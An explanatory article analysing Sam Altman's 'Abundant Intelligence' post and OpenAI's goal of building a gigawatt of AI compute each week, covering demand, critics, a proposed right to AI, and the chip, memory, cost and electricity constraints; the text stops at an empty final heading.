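# Sam Altman's "Abundant Intelligence" and the goal of a gigawatt of compute per week

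## What the post says and when it was written

"Abundant Intelligence" is a post of a few hundred words that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published on his personal blog on 23 September 2025. He argued that the world will need far more computing capacity for AI, and he set OpenAI the goal of building a "factory" that produces a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, or 52 gigawatts a year. People remember the post mainly for this goal, and Altman has returned to it several times since.

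### Compute and gigawatts

"Compute" is the industry's word for the capacity to train and run AI models: the chips, the networks that join them and the buildings that house them. Training makes or improves a model, while inference is running a finished model for its users, as when ChatGPT answers a question. Speaking to investors in 2026, Altman compared training to the 22 years a person may spend on an education, and inference to the second in which the educated adult solves a physics problem (Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*). OpenAI needs capacity for both. Axios (2025) reported in August, a month before the post, that a growing share of the company's capacity was going to users' queries rather than to new models.

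A gigawatt is a billion watts of power, the rate at which equipment draws electricity. A gigawatt of compute is AI hardware that draws that much when it runs. An American home draws about 1.2 kilowatts on average over a year, so one gigawatt would supply roughly 800,000 homes. Each week's gigawatt would add to the previous ones, so after a year at the weekly rate, 52 gigawatts of new hardware would be drawing power at the same time.

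People measure computing capacity in watts partly because chips change with every generation, so a count of chips means little from one year to the next, while a site's power supply stays fixed for much longer. Power is also often in short supply. The research firm SemiAnalysis, writing in 2026 about OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeno, explained that the company was limited by data-centre power, not by money or floor space. OpenAI therefore designed the chip to get as much output as possible from each megawatt.

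Altman's post does not specify whether the gigawatt covers only the computing equipment (its IT power) or the whole site, which always draws more because it includes cooling and other building loads. A gigawatt also does not measure useful work. At the BlackRock summit, Altman estimated that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about a thousandfold between OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and its GPT-5.4, in roughly 16 months, though he was unsure of the exact period. Even if he was off by a good deal, a gigawatt in 2030 will do far more than a gigawatt did in 2025, so a goal set in gigawatts is mainly a goal for construction and electricity.

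### The week of the post

Altman published the post amid a run of announcements. The day before, OpenAI (2025) and the chip maker Nvidia had announced a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. On the day of the post, OpenAI and its partners announced five more sites for Stargate. Stargate is the data-centre venture that OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced in January 2025, with plans to spend up to $500 billion in the United States by 2029. The name later came to cover OpenAI's data-centre plans in general.

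So readers saw the weekly goal alongside agreements that looked enormous by any earlier standard but small next to the goal. At a gigawatt a week, OpenAI would build all the capacity covered by the Nvidia agreement in ten weeks.

### The argument in Altman's order

Altman began by writing that growth in the use of AI services had been "astonishing" and that OpenAI expected it to become more so. He gave no figure for either the past or the expected growth. In Texas the same week, he said that ChatGPT usage had risen tenfold in 18 months, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had reported more than 700 million weekly active users in its announcement with Nvidia.

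The next sentence drew most of the comment. Altman wrote that as AI gets smarter, access to it will be one of the main forces behind economic activity. He added that such access is "maybe eventually something we consider a fundamental human right". He stated the economic prediction without qualification, but the words "maybe", "eventually" and "we consider" make the second claim a guess about what people will come to think. He did not propose a right to AI or discuss who would have to provide it. He also predicted, again without qualification, that almost everyone will want more AI working on their behalf.

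Altman concluded from this that OpenAI needed infrastructure to supply inference compute to run its models and training compute to keep improving them. He described the company's preparations cautiously, writing that it was "putting the groundwork in place" to expand its ambitions.

In the post's best-known illustration, Altman wrote that if AI stays on the trajectory OpenAI expects, maybe 10 gigawatts of compute would let it work out how to cure cancer, or how to give every student on earth customised tutoring. A world short of compute would have to choose which to put first, he argued, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build". The whole passage depends on that "if", Altman qualified the cancer example with "maybe", and he offered no calculation that leads from 10 gigawatts to either result. The figure happens to match the size of the Nvidia agreement. Nobody could check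 it as an estimate, so it is best read as an example of what scarcity would mean.

Altman called the vision "simple": OpenAI wants a "factory" that produces "a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week". He warned that execution would be "extremely difficult", that it would take "years to get to this milestone", and that it would need innovation at every level, including chips, power, building and robotics. He also wrote that he believed it was possible and thought it would be "the coolest and most important infrastructure project ever".

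"Factory" is a figure of speech here, since no single plant makes data centres. Altman appears to have meant a supply chain and a building method regular enough to produce gigawatts of computing capacity at a steady pace. He did not specify what a gigawatt would cost, who would own what was built, whether OpenAI would use all of it, or what year the factory would reach full speed.

Altman also wrote that OpenAI was particularly excited to build "a lot of this" in the United States, a preference that leaves room for sites abroad. He said other countries were building things like chip plants and new energy production much faster than America was, and that he wanted to help reverse that trend. He named no other country in the post, but at the BlackRock summit the following year he said that the United States led in AI infrastructure and that China was moving much faster.

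At the end of the post, Altman promised that OpenAI would talk about its plans and partners over the next couple of months, and later in the year about how it was financing them. These were the only promises in the post with rough dates. He expected the money to come because "increasing compute is the literal key to increasing revenue", which he stated as fact. He had made the same case to reporters in August. According to Axios, he said OpenAI could spend $300 billion and sell $400 billion in services, and that without the data centres it would keep disappointing its customers. He also hinted then at a "new kind of financial instrument for financing compute".

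By early October, OpenAI had announced agreements with the chip designer AMD and the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix. In an October interview for his business newsletter Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Ben Thompson asked Altman who would pay for the deals. Altman said he expected OpenAI's revenue to pay for them. He agreed that the partners would need to raise money before that revenue arrived, and said OpenAI was still working on plans to help them.

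### The note to staff

On the day of the post, Altman also sent OpenAI's employees a Slack note, which the journalist Alex Heath revealed. In it he went further than he had in public. He gave a target of 250 gigawatts of total capacity by 2033, expected to reach a gigawatt a week "in several years", and put the cost in the trillions of dollars. He also told staff about a new industrial compute team to take on the work.

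Other outlets picked up the larger number within days. The Information's *Special Report* (2025), the first issue of a newsletter on AI infrastructure, described it as 250 gigawatts "in total" and compared it to about a third of peak power consumption in the United States. The Bloomberg columnist Liam Denning (2025) made the same comparison in *Altman's AI Power Grab Is Tone Deaf and Infeasible*. He complained about the timing, since electricity bills were rising, grid operators were warning of blackouts, and data centres were linked to both. In a separate article, The Information judged that Altman was unlikely to reach 250 gigawatts by 2033 unless nuclear fusion or AI servers in space arrived soon. That article also cited what it called conservative projections by banks such as JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, which put AI compute for the whole United States at a little over 100 gigawatts by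 2030. RAND, a research institute, and others had projected more than 300. Altman's date is three years later, but his target for a single company was of the same order as these forecasts for the entire country.

The 2033 target is a total and the weekly goal is a rate, so readers can use the target to estimate when OpenAI would have to reach that rate. A factory producing a gigawatt a week needs 250 weeks, or about four years and ten months, to produce 250 gigawatts. To finish by the end of 2033 without counting anything built earlier, it would have to be at full speed by about March 2029. With a gradual build-up, it could reach a gigawatt a week later than that, but would then have to exceed that rate. If OpenAI's rate of building rose in a straight line from zero at the start of 2026 and met the target, it would pass 52 gigawatts a year, or about one a week, in the second half of 2032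 and exceed 62 gigawatts a year by the end of 2033. Both dates loosely fit "several years", but they are inferences from the target, and Altman gave neither.

### How Altman has restated the goal

The 2033 target is the closest Altman is known to have come to giving a date for the weekly goal. He set it in a message that he did not write for the public, and he has been more careful in his public statements.

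The fullest restatement came five weeks after the post, on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI held a livestream about its new corporate structure. According to the transcript, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025), OpenAI had committed to a little over 30 gigawatts, and Altman was comfortable with that. But he said of the gigawatt-a-week factory, "we're not committing to this yet, but we are having conversations about it." He called it "our aspiration", hoped for a price per gigawatt far below the current one, and said the plan depended on successful research, demand and a lot of revenue growth. He said it would be "some time" before OpenAI could afford to "pull the trigger".

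Altman gave no date for the factory in his prepared remarks on infrastructure, even though the same presentation included dates for OpenAI's research goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had just announced internal goals of an AI system able to work as a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman repeated both and warned that OpenAI had missed goals "miserably" before, so the company was willing to publish dates it might badly miss.

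He restated the goal on X the next day. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Add 1 Gigawatt of Compute Per Week*, he wrote that OpenAI would like to reach the weekly rate "at a greatly reduced cost relative to today". By the end of October, lower cost was close to being a condition of the goal, though it had not been part of it in September.

Altman described the buildout in less specific terms in late April 2026, when Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, interviewed him on stage. In *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had to become a "mega mega scale token factory" (tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and writes). Asked about the spending, he called the buildout the most expensive infrastructure project the world had ever undertaken. He said he had no good answer to how much would be enough, because demand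 for intelligence at a low enough price was "effectively uncapped". He did not mention the weekly rate or a year in that answer.

The weekly figure had returned by the middle of 2026, when Altman appeared on the investing podcast Invest Like the Best. The show notes list "the plan to build a gigawatt of new capacity every week" among the topics. "Plan" is a firmer word than "aspiration", but the summary is the programme's, so on its own it is weak evidence that Altman had hardened his position.

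By the autumn, Altman's emphasis had shifted to robots, which he had put last in the post's list of areas that needed innovation. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will point its robots at building data centres* (Constantin, 2026) reports on his interview with John Collison, Patrick's brother and Stripe co-founder, released on 29 October 2026. Altman told Collison that "self-replicating data centers" were "within grasp". He described AI-controlled robots that would run chip factories, build turbines or solar panels, and build the data centres, "and so we'll try to make a lot of really cheap compute". Collison asked whether permits and parts were a bigger obstacle than labour. Altman replied that robots could make more of the parts, which would end the shortage "over a long period of time".

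## The case for more compute and its critics

Altman argues for building at this rate because people want more AI than existing hardware can supply. While hardware is scarce, he says, someone has to decide which good uses go without. More compute would make that decision unnecessary and bring in revenue to pay for further compute. The post makes this argument in a few sentences, and Altman explained much of the reasoning in later interviews.

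### Demand

On the day of the post, Altman told reporters in Abilene, Texas, that all the capacity OpenAI was planning would not meet even the demand for ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). At the BlackRock summit in March 2026, he said OpenAI was always short of capacity and would remain so unless it changed course. In Rev's transcript, he also says that large Indian companies asked how much capacity they could buy and how long they could reserve it, and wanted to settle the matter before he left the room.

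Usage has kept growing. In *Building abundant intelligence* (July 2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, reported more than a billion active users and two million businesses. She wrote that people send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up.

Much of this demand, however, is for a free product. In *To get AI right, it should be a right*, OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane (2025), wrote that most of the company's users were on free tiers. High demand for a free product is weak evidence that people would pay what it costs to serve them. The Indian companies are better evidence because they were offering to pay.

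Altman has also conceded that current demand does not justify the pace. In a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, an interview with two investors in the autumn of 2025, he said OpenAI would still expand if it had only today's models, but "would not be going this aggressive". He was betting on models that OpenAI expected to have in a year or two. Asked about the upper limit, he pointed to the share of world output that consists of knowledge work, since "we don't do robots yet". That is a very high ceiling on demand. Altman did not derive the weekly goal from any estimate of demand, so he gave readers no reason to prefer 52 gigawatts a year to 20 or 100.

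His prediction that access to AI will drive the economy depends on the same future models. Economists call inventions like the steam engine and the electric motor "general-purpose technologies" because they spread into most industries, keep improving and prompt further inventions. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) cite research suggesting that AI may soon qualify. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) compare AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America in the 1920s, but acknowledge that electricity did not transform every household immediately and that its benefits reached people unevenly. The comparison makes Altman's prediction plausible over decades, but OpenAI has to pay for its hardware much sooner.

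### What scarcity costs

OpenAI already rations its chips. Altman told a16z that when chips run short, research almost always gets them before products do, and that he wanted more capacity partly to avoid "such painful decisions". At the BlackRock summit, he said that if there is too little AI for everyone, either the price rises until it mostly goes to rich people, or society decides centrally what to use it for, which he thought almost always goes badly. He concluded that the best thing was "to just flood the market".

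Altman's most vivid example is the choice between curing cancer and tutoring every student, but he doesn't say how long either project would need the hardware. A gigawatt measures a rate, so "10 gigawatts" doesn't specify an amount of work without a duration. Running at 10 gigawatts uses 87.6 terawatt-hours of electricity in a year, or about 7.3 in a month. If each project needed 10 gigawatts for a year, OpenAI could run one after the other and finish both in two years. In that case, scarcity would delay the second project by a year.

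That delay could still do terrible harm, since cancer kills about ten million people a year. But its length also depends on how fast OpenAI can build, and at a gigawatt per week the second 10 gigawatts would take ten weeks.

Altman wrote of working out how to provide tutoring, which is a project with an end, but tutoring students is a service that occupies hardware for as long as they use it. The world has roughly 1.6 billion students, so 10 gigawatts would give each of them about 6 watts around the clock, or 150 watts while studying if each studied for an hour a day at evenly spread times. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts and can handle many conversations at once. School timetables would concentrate demand at certain hours, but tutoring everyone by text would probably fit within Altman's 10 gigawatts.

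Cancer research and tutoring also compete for compute with less noble uses. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) quotes Altman's weekly goal as a sign of runaway growth and suggests making the choice he wants to avoid, by allowing the most compute-intensive AI for work such as cancer research and climate modelling and restricting it for holiday planning, personalised advertising and entertainment. OpenAI was running its video app Sora at the time. Altman defended the app to a16z by saying that people need some fun and that it would use only a small fraction of the company's compute.

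A list of approved uses would require officials to judge the worth of millions of tasks, so Altman's distrust of central planning is reasonable there. Wiesner and colleagues also propose taxing the environmental costs of computing, which is harder for him to dismiss because it would leave the choice to users.

### Whether compute limits tutoring

More chips would help students only if a chip shortage is keeping them from getting good tutoring. Researchers reported two relevant randomised trials in 2026.

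The more encouraging study is Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a trial of the company's own product with 1,763 pupils at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half the mathematics classes to use Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Gemini. For eight weeks, teachers used it in half of these classes' weekly maths lessons, with pupils sharing devices in pairs, while the other classes continued as usual. The Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Pupils who were already good at maths gained most. The researchers called the programme "not a technological fix" and considered the teachers' contribution as essential as Gemini's.

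*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a longer trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Over two school years, randomly chosen grades spent their daily remedial maths sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo available beside each exercise. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without the AI. Although 96% of pupils tried the tutor, the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, instead emphasised the implied gain of 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of active participation. That figure is a fair measure of the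 whole programme, but it does not separate the tutor's effect from that of the practice.

AI help can also do harm. Oreopoulos and Low cite a 2025 experiment in which Bastani and colleagues gave high school students unrestricted access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The students solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams without it. A version restricted to tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm.

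The Tennessee pupils had a tutor one click away and mostly ignored it, so more of the same tutoring would have done little for them. The programme in Sierra Leone needed devices, trained teachers and time in the school day. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that two billion people still lack internet access, which is an obstacle to any plan to reach every student on earth.

Altman's defenders could reply that more compute can also make a tutor better. Oreopoulos and Low accept that voice, vision or a memory of the student might engage pupils, and these features generally take more computing than text. They also put the cost of the Tennessee programme at about $15 per pupil a year, compared with several thousand dollars for intensive human tutoring. Khan Academy has since tried a simpler way to increase low use, setting Khanmigo to open by default on the exercise page in January 2026 and later redesigning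 the site so that the tutor starts up during practice.

### Whether compute limits cancer research

Altman told a16z that a model "certainly can't" cure cancer yet. Running 2025's models on more hardware would not have changed that, so the cancer example depends on better models, which OpenAI hopes to train with the added compute.

In the same interview, he said that GPT-5 was already producing small pieces of new science, including a mathematical discovery, and that he expected models to make important discoveries within two years. By late 2026, AI had solved open problems in mathematics. These results are evidence against the view that models can only rearrange what people already know.

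Mathematics is also the field where compute should help most, because a model can generate arguments and a proof checker can test them without physical experiments. Cancer researchers have to test a drug in cells, then usually in animals, then in patients, and a trial that measures five-year survival needs at least five years of follow-up. AI could help them choose better drugs and design better trials, which would save years lost to failures, but it cannot shorten the wait for patients' outcomes. OpenAI wrote in a submission to the White House science office that AI had helped scientists see patterns sooner and test ideas faster without replacing them.

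Models may one day simulate human biology well enough to replace many experiments. But researchers would first have to check the simulations against real patients, and until then, a second 10 gigawatts would speed up only part of the work.

### Revenue and falling prices

At the BlackRock summit, Altman described OpenAI's business as selling tokens and said that without enough compute, "we either can't sell it or the price gets really high". If customers are waiting, more capacity means more sales. But the hardware is profitable only if those customers spend more than it costs to buy and run, so Altman overstated the case when he called compute the "literal key" to revenue in the post.

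Suppliers may also be funding some of the apparent demand themselves. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key" to OpenAI's revenue growth* relays the complaint that Nvidia invests in companies like OpenAI, which spend the money on Nvidia chips. Telecom suppliers similarly financed their customers during the dotcom bubble, and demand later collapsed. An important difference, according to the article, is that AI companies already have products that sell.

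Gains in efficiency could also weaken the case for more compute. Suppose the cost of a given task fell tenfold in a year, which is much slower than the thousandfold fall in about 16 months that Altman estimated at the BlackRock summit. If energy use fell in step with cost, a workload that needed 10 gigawatts one year would need only one the next. OpenAI's customers would have to run ten times as much of the same work to keep the same hardware busy, and 20 times as much to justify twice the hardware. The increase needed is smaller in practice because customers also move on to harder tasks that only the newest models can do, but a company that expects such savings still needs a good reason to build so much.

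In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Altman whether investing in compute might be a bet against progress, if superintelligence turned out to need little compute. Altman replied that people always want more energy when it is cheaper, and that he would take the same bet on compute "every day". He was more worried that the industry might be pursuing a "dead-end paradigm". If computing moved to optical machines, for example, OpenAI would keep its energy supply but would have to replace almost everything else.

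In August, *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) named the Jevons paradox as the principle behind his answer. William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, because cheaper power made new uses worthwhile. Friar expects the same of AI. When a unit of useful intelligence costs less, a company can review every contract or tailor its analysis to every customer.

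Greater efficiency raises total consumption only if demand grows by more than efficiency does. Wiesner and colleagues report that between 2010 and 2018 the computation done in data centres grew by 550%, while their electricity use grew by about 6%, because efficiency rose nearly as fast. They think AI models that reason at length will be different, since such models can turn almost any amount of computing into better answers. So they accept Friar's mechanism but conclude that governments should cap or tax the energy used. In her essay, Friar gives no figure for how much demand grows when prices fall.

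Her July essay offers a rough test. OpenAI had just cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%. Customers would have to buy five times as many of its tokens to keep revenue level. Consumption could therefore rise sharply, as Jevons would predict, while OpenAI earned less.

In that essay Friar also wrote that "the objective is not to build the most infrastructure". OpenAI would instead deploy capacity "against credible demand", and projects would advance partly by meeting technical and commercial milestones. She kept Altman's word "abundant" and his belief that growth pays for further growth, but gave no target in gigawatts in either essay. The two positions are compatible if demand becomes large enough. Still, Altman's vision was itself a rate of construction, and Friar made a considerable change by having that rate depend on what customers turn out to want. Her test is also hard to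 reconcile with flooding the market, which means supplying more than buyers have yet asked for.

Altman does not see efficiency as a substitute for building. At the BlackRock summit, he said he hoped for "a miracle" in efficiency per watt to give OpenAI time to build.

### A right to AI

In the post, Altman only guessed that people might come to consider access to AI a human right. Lehane had argued for it outright a month earlier. His "Right to AI" covered widely available, useful free tools but not unmediated access to the most advanced systems. He also asked governments to speed up planning for data centres and new energy generation.

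Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 already includes a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. They argue that people have the clearest claim to a technology when it is the only or best feasible way to secure something basic, such as health or education. They doubt that most uses of AI meet this condition yet, though they expect that this could change. If people have a right to something, someone has to provide it, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that the duty to uphold human rights first fell mainly on states. They also say the claim ends once people's basic needs are met. On this reasoning, a child without a teacher might have a right to a free AI tutor, but an office worker who wants ten more agents would have no right to them.

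A right to AI can even count against the buildout. In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) argue that the public has a claim on AI because companies trained it on knowledge the public produced. They also hold that future generations have a claim on energy. They would therefore share out a limited supply of AI, with fair access and limits on energy use written into law, rather than remove the limit on supply as Altman wants.

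Earlier in 2025, Altman had also floated sharing compute by giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", or alternatively "relentlessly driving the cost of intelligence as low as possible", Futurism reported. A budget would be a concrete right, since each person would be owed a definite amount. The 250 gigawatts in his note to staff, divided among 8.5 billion people, would come to about 29 watts each. In "Abundant Intelligence" he relied instead on making compute abundant, which doesn't oblige anyone to provide it.

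By March 2026 Altman was describing intelligence as a utility that people would buy "from us on a meter". Tom's Guide's *'People will buy intelligence from us on a meter'* reported that this unsettled critics, perhaps because intelligence drives human decisions and creativity in a way that electricity does not. A metered service can still be a right, as water is in many places. But governments commonly require water and power companies to serve everyone in their area, and regulators often control their prices. If AI became a right on that model, OpenAI could expect similar obligations.

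Some critics object that OpenAI is describing its own product as a right. In April 2026 the company published a policy paper that again proposed a "Right to AI". Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, called it marketing copy presented as policy. He noted that OpenAI moved straight from the needs of schools, libraries and poor communities to a request for subsidies and faster expansion of energy infrastructure. But OpenAI also proposed that data centres pay their own energy costs, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper* (2026). Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* found suspicion of OpenAI's motives warranted but considered the policy paper more comprehensive than anything public institutions had produced.

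OpenAI's commercial interest is a reason to examine its remedy closely, but it does not make the claim false. Crowcroft and colleagues, who had no chatbot to sell, reached a related conclusion. Salvaggio recalls that OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have created a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The cluster would have widened access to compute without making people depend on OpenAI.

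The journalist Karen Hao objects to the buildout on broader grounds. In her book *Empire of AI* (2025), she compares OpenAI and its rivals to colonial empires that take data, labour, land and energy from many people and concentrate the resulting wealth and power in a few companies. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) explains that compute contributes to this because companies with more of it can make better models, which attract customers, whose money pays for the next generation of hardware. Friar describes nearly the same cycle and calls it OpenAI's "compounding advantage".

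Altman and Pachocki wrote that they do not want a few companies, governments or individuals to hold most of the power, and that wide access is part of the answer. Cheap AI would let far more people benefit from the technology, but using a model gives a person no control over it. Academic researchers without industrial-scale compute may also be unable to reproduce or challenge the companies' claims about their most advanced systems.

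## What a gigawatt a week would require

Altman published no calculation behind the weekly goal, but most of the figures needed for one are available for a site that OpenAI already uses in Abilene, Texas. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), an entry in Epoch AI's directory of large data centres, lists the campus at 824 megawatts of IT power and 1.02 million H100-equivalents, with an estimated capital cost of $31.2 billion. An H100-equivalent is the computing performance of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The power figure is the most certain of the three, because Oracle, which owns the chips, confirmed in September 2026 that six of the eight buildings came to 618 megawatts, or 103 each.

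Scaling Abilene up to 52 gigawatts a year assumes that Altman meant IT power and that future hardware will resemble Abilene's. If he meant power for the whole site, including cooling, OpenAI would need perhaps 15% less computing equipment.

### Chips and memory

At Abilene's ratio, 52 gigawatts of equipment comes to about 64 million H100-equivalents. Each chip at Abilene performs like about 2.5 H100s, so this would take about 25 million chips. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) stated that more than 5 gigawatts of planned capacity would run more than 2 million chips, which works out to a similar number, about 21 million for 52 gigawatts. The two estimates are about as close as could be expected, since OpenAI rounded both of its numbers and may have been counting whole-site power.

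The world doesn't yet make that many in a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that the stock tripled during that year. Sales in 2025 were therefore about 13 million, and OpenAI would need almost five times as many every year. Epoch AI expected the stock to double or triple again in 2026, which implies sales of 20 to 40 million. Even at the top of that range, OpenAI would need 1.6 times the world's output.

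H100-equivalents measure theoretical peak performance, so a comparison in watts is a useful check. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, all the chips in its database at launch would draw a little over 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that data centres draw roughly twice the rated power of their chips, which brings the total to about 20 gigawatts. Adding a gigawatt a week for a year would add 52 gigawatts, about two and a half times that total.

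Some parts of these chips are much scarcer than others. The main parts are logic dies, which do the calculating, and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data fast enough to keep them busy. Manufacturers join the two with an advanced form of packaging called CoWoS. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies in 2025, but more than 90% of the high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging. Making five times as many chips would take about 60% of 2025's advanced logic production, which would leave less for phone and computer makers, though they could survive it. But less than 10% of the memory and packaging was left for such an increase.

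Packaging capacity is expanding quickly. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC was aiming for 140,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain*. That would be about 1.7 million a year, compared with roughly 600,000 in 2025. OpenAI would need around 2.6 million a year if each wafer yielded as much computing power as in 2025.

Memory is the harder problem, and Epoch AI found that it replaced packaging as the bottleneck during 2025. Somala (2026) reported in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* that the four designers' spending on memory rose from about $12 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2025. At 2025 prices, a gigawatt a week would require roughly $150 billion of memory a year.

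In the October 2026 interview on Cheeky Pint, John Collison asked Altman why high prices had not already brought more supply. According to Constantin's account, Altman replied, "I think the invisible hand is failing right now." He said memory makers remember almost going bankrupt after building too many factories, so they stay careful. This caution is reasonable from their side, because a memory plant takes years to build and its owner bears the loss if demand for AI falls in the meantime.

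Customers can take on some of that risk. The newsletter Memorandum, citing Reuters, reported that technology companies had offered to finance dedicated production lines at SK Hynix, the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory, and to help pay for the machines that print its chips. If such offers become common, the caution Altman complains of could ease, but the plants would still take time to build.

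### Money

Dividing Abilene's $31.2 billion by its 824 megawatts gives about $38 billion per gigawatt, or almost $2 trillion a year at a gigawatt a week. Other estimates are higher, partly because they include more costs. Citi's analysts included energy infrastructure, according to Nenni's *OpenAI would have to spend over $1 trillion*. PYMNTS reported that Altman's figure for the capacity OpenAI had committed to by October 2025 was a "total cost of ownership", which normally includes running costs. techpartner.news' *Altman touts trillion-dollar AI vision as OpenAI restructures to chase scale* gave a figure for capital cost alone.

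| Estimate | Cost per gigawatt | Cost of 52 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene's capital cost, from Epoch AI | $38 billion | $2.0 trillion |
| Capital cost in October 2025, from techpartner.news | over $40 billion | over $2.1 trillion |
| Altman's $1.4 trillion for about 30 GW, from PYMNTS | $47 billion | $2.4 trillion |
| Citi, including energy infrastructure, from Nenni | $50 billion | $2.6 trillion |
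| Altman's target | $20 billion | $1.0 trillion |

Epoch AI expected the entire industry's capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3% of American GDP. At Abilene's price per gigawatt, OpenAI alone would need to spend twice that each year to build a gigawatt a week. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, expects total spending of more than $10 trillion by the end of the decade. OpenAI would spend about that much by itself if it built a gigawatt a week for five years.

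Altman set the $20 billion target in an October 2025 livestream. Slashdot's *OpenAI Wants To Get To $1 Trillion a Year in Infrastructure Spend*, quoting Axios, describes it as the cost of a gigawatt. But Briefly's *5 interesting quotes from Sam Altman's livestream* quotes him as saying "$20 billion over that five-year lifecycle of that equipment", which could mean that the target includes five years of running costs. If it does, electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American industry pays, would use up $3.5 billion per gigawatt. That would leave OpenAI about $16.5 billion for everything else, less than half of what Abilene cost.

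Altman did not explain how the cost would fall so far. Most of it goes on chips, servers and networks, so cheaper buildings would not be enough. OpenAI needs hardware that costs less per watt, and the usual progress in chips would not be enough to provide it. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, but this makes calculations cheaper without necessarily making a gigawatt cheaper.

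The largest saving might come from reducing the markup that chip designers charge over the cost of their components. Somala's figures imply that the four designers spent a little over $50 billion on components in 2025, while customers paid tens of billions of dollars a quarter for the finished chips. OpenAI could keep some of that markup by using its own chip, Jalapeno. But designing a chip in-house doesn't make memory cheaper, and memory had grown to 63% of component costs by the end of 2025.

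### Electricity

Adding a gigawatt a week would add 52 gigawatts in a year, and hardware drawing that much power continuously would use about 455 terawatt-hours annually. The International Energy Agency estimated that all the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, so each year of building at this rate would increase annual demand by nearly that amount.

That figure leaves out cooling and assumes the equipment always runs at full power. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) assumes that servers training AI models draw about 14% less power on average than at their peak, which roughly offsets the power for cooling. The supply still has to cover the peak. In the paper's model, a site with 100,000 chips has about 106 megawatts of computing equipment and needs a supply of 131 megawatts, including a safety margin.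 At the same ratio, OpenAI would need about 64 gigawatts of new supply a year.

Liam Denning considered this kind of growth infeasible in a column, reprinted by the Taipei Times, about the 250-gigawatt target in Altman's note to staff. His main argument concerned gas, the most practical source of new power that can run on demand. Hugh Wynne, a utilities analyst, told him that the United States' fastest sustained rate of adding gas plants in the past 15 years was 12.5 gigawatts a year. Doubling that rate immediately would add 200 gigawatts in eight years. That would still be too little for 200 gigawatts of data centres, because turbines cannot run at full capacity all the time, and OpenAI's competitors want dozens of gigawatts each.

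American builders have been faster in the past. Denning recalls that they built more than 200 gigawatts of gas plants in the first decade of the 2000s, or over 20 gigawatts a year. He treats this as a warning, because demand then stopped growing and many of the owners went bankrupt. But it also shows that building faster than the peak of the past 15 years is physically possible. Turbine production is now the tighter limit. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years for new turbines and, in some regions, more than five years for a grid connection.

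Altman's preferred source is nuclear power. Andrew Chien, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, said that as far as he knew, less than a gigawatt of new nuclear power could reach the American grid before 2030 (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman's AI empire will devour as much power as New York*). That is less than Altman's goal for a single week. Chien expected wind, solar, gas and new kinds of storage to supply most of the power. Fengqi You, an energy engineer at Cornell, thought nuclear power might be unavoidable in the long run, but saw little spare capacity of any kind in the short term.

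### Ways around the shortage

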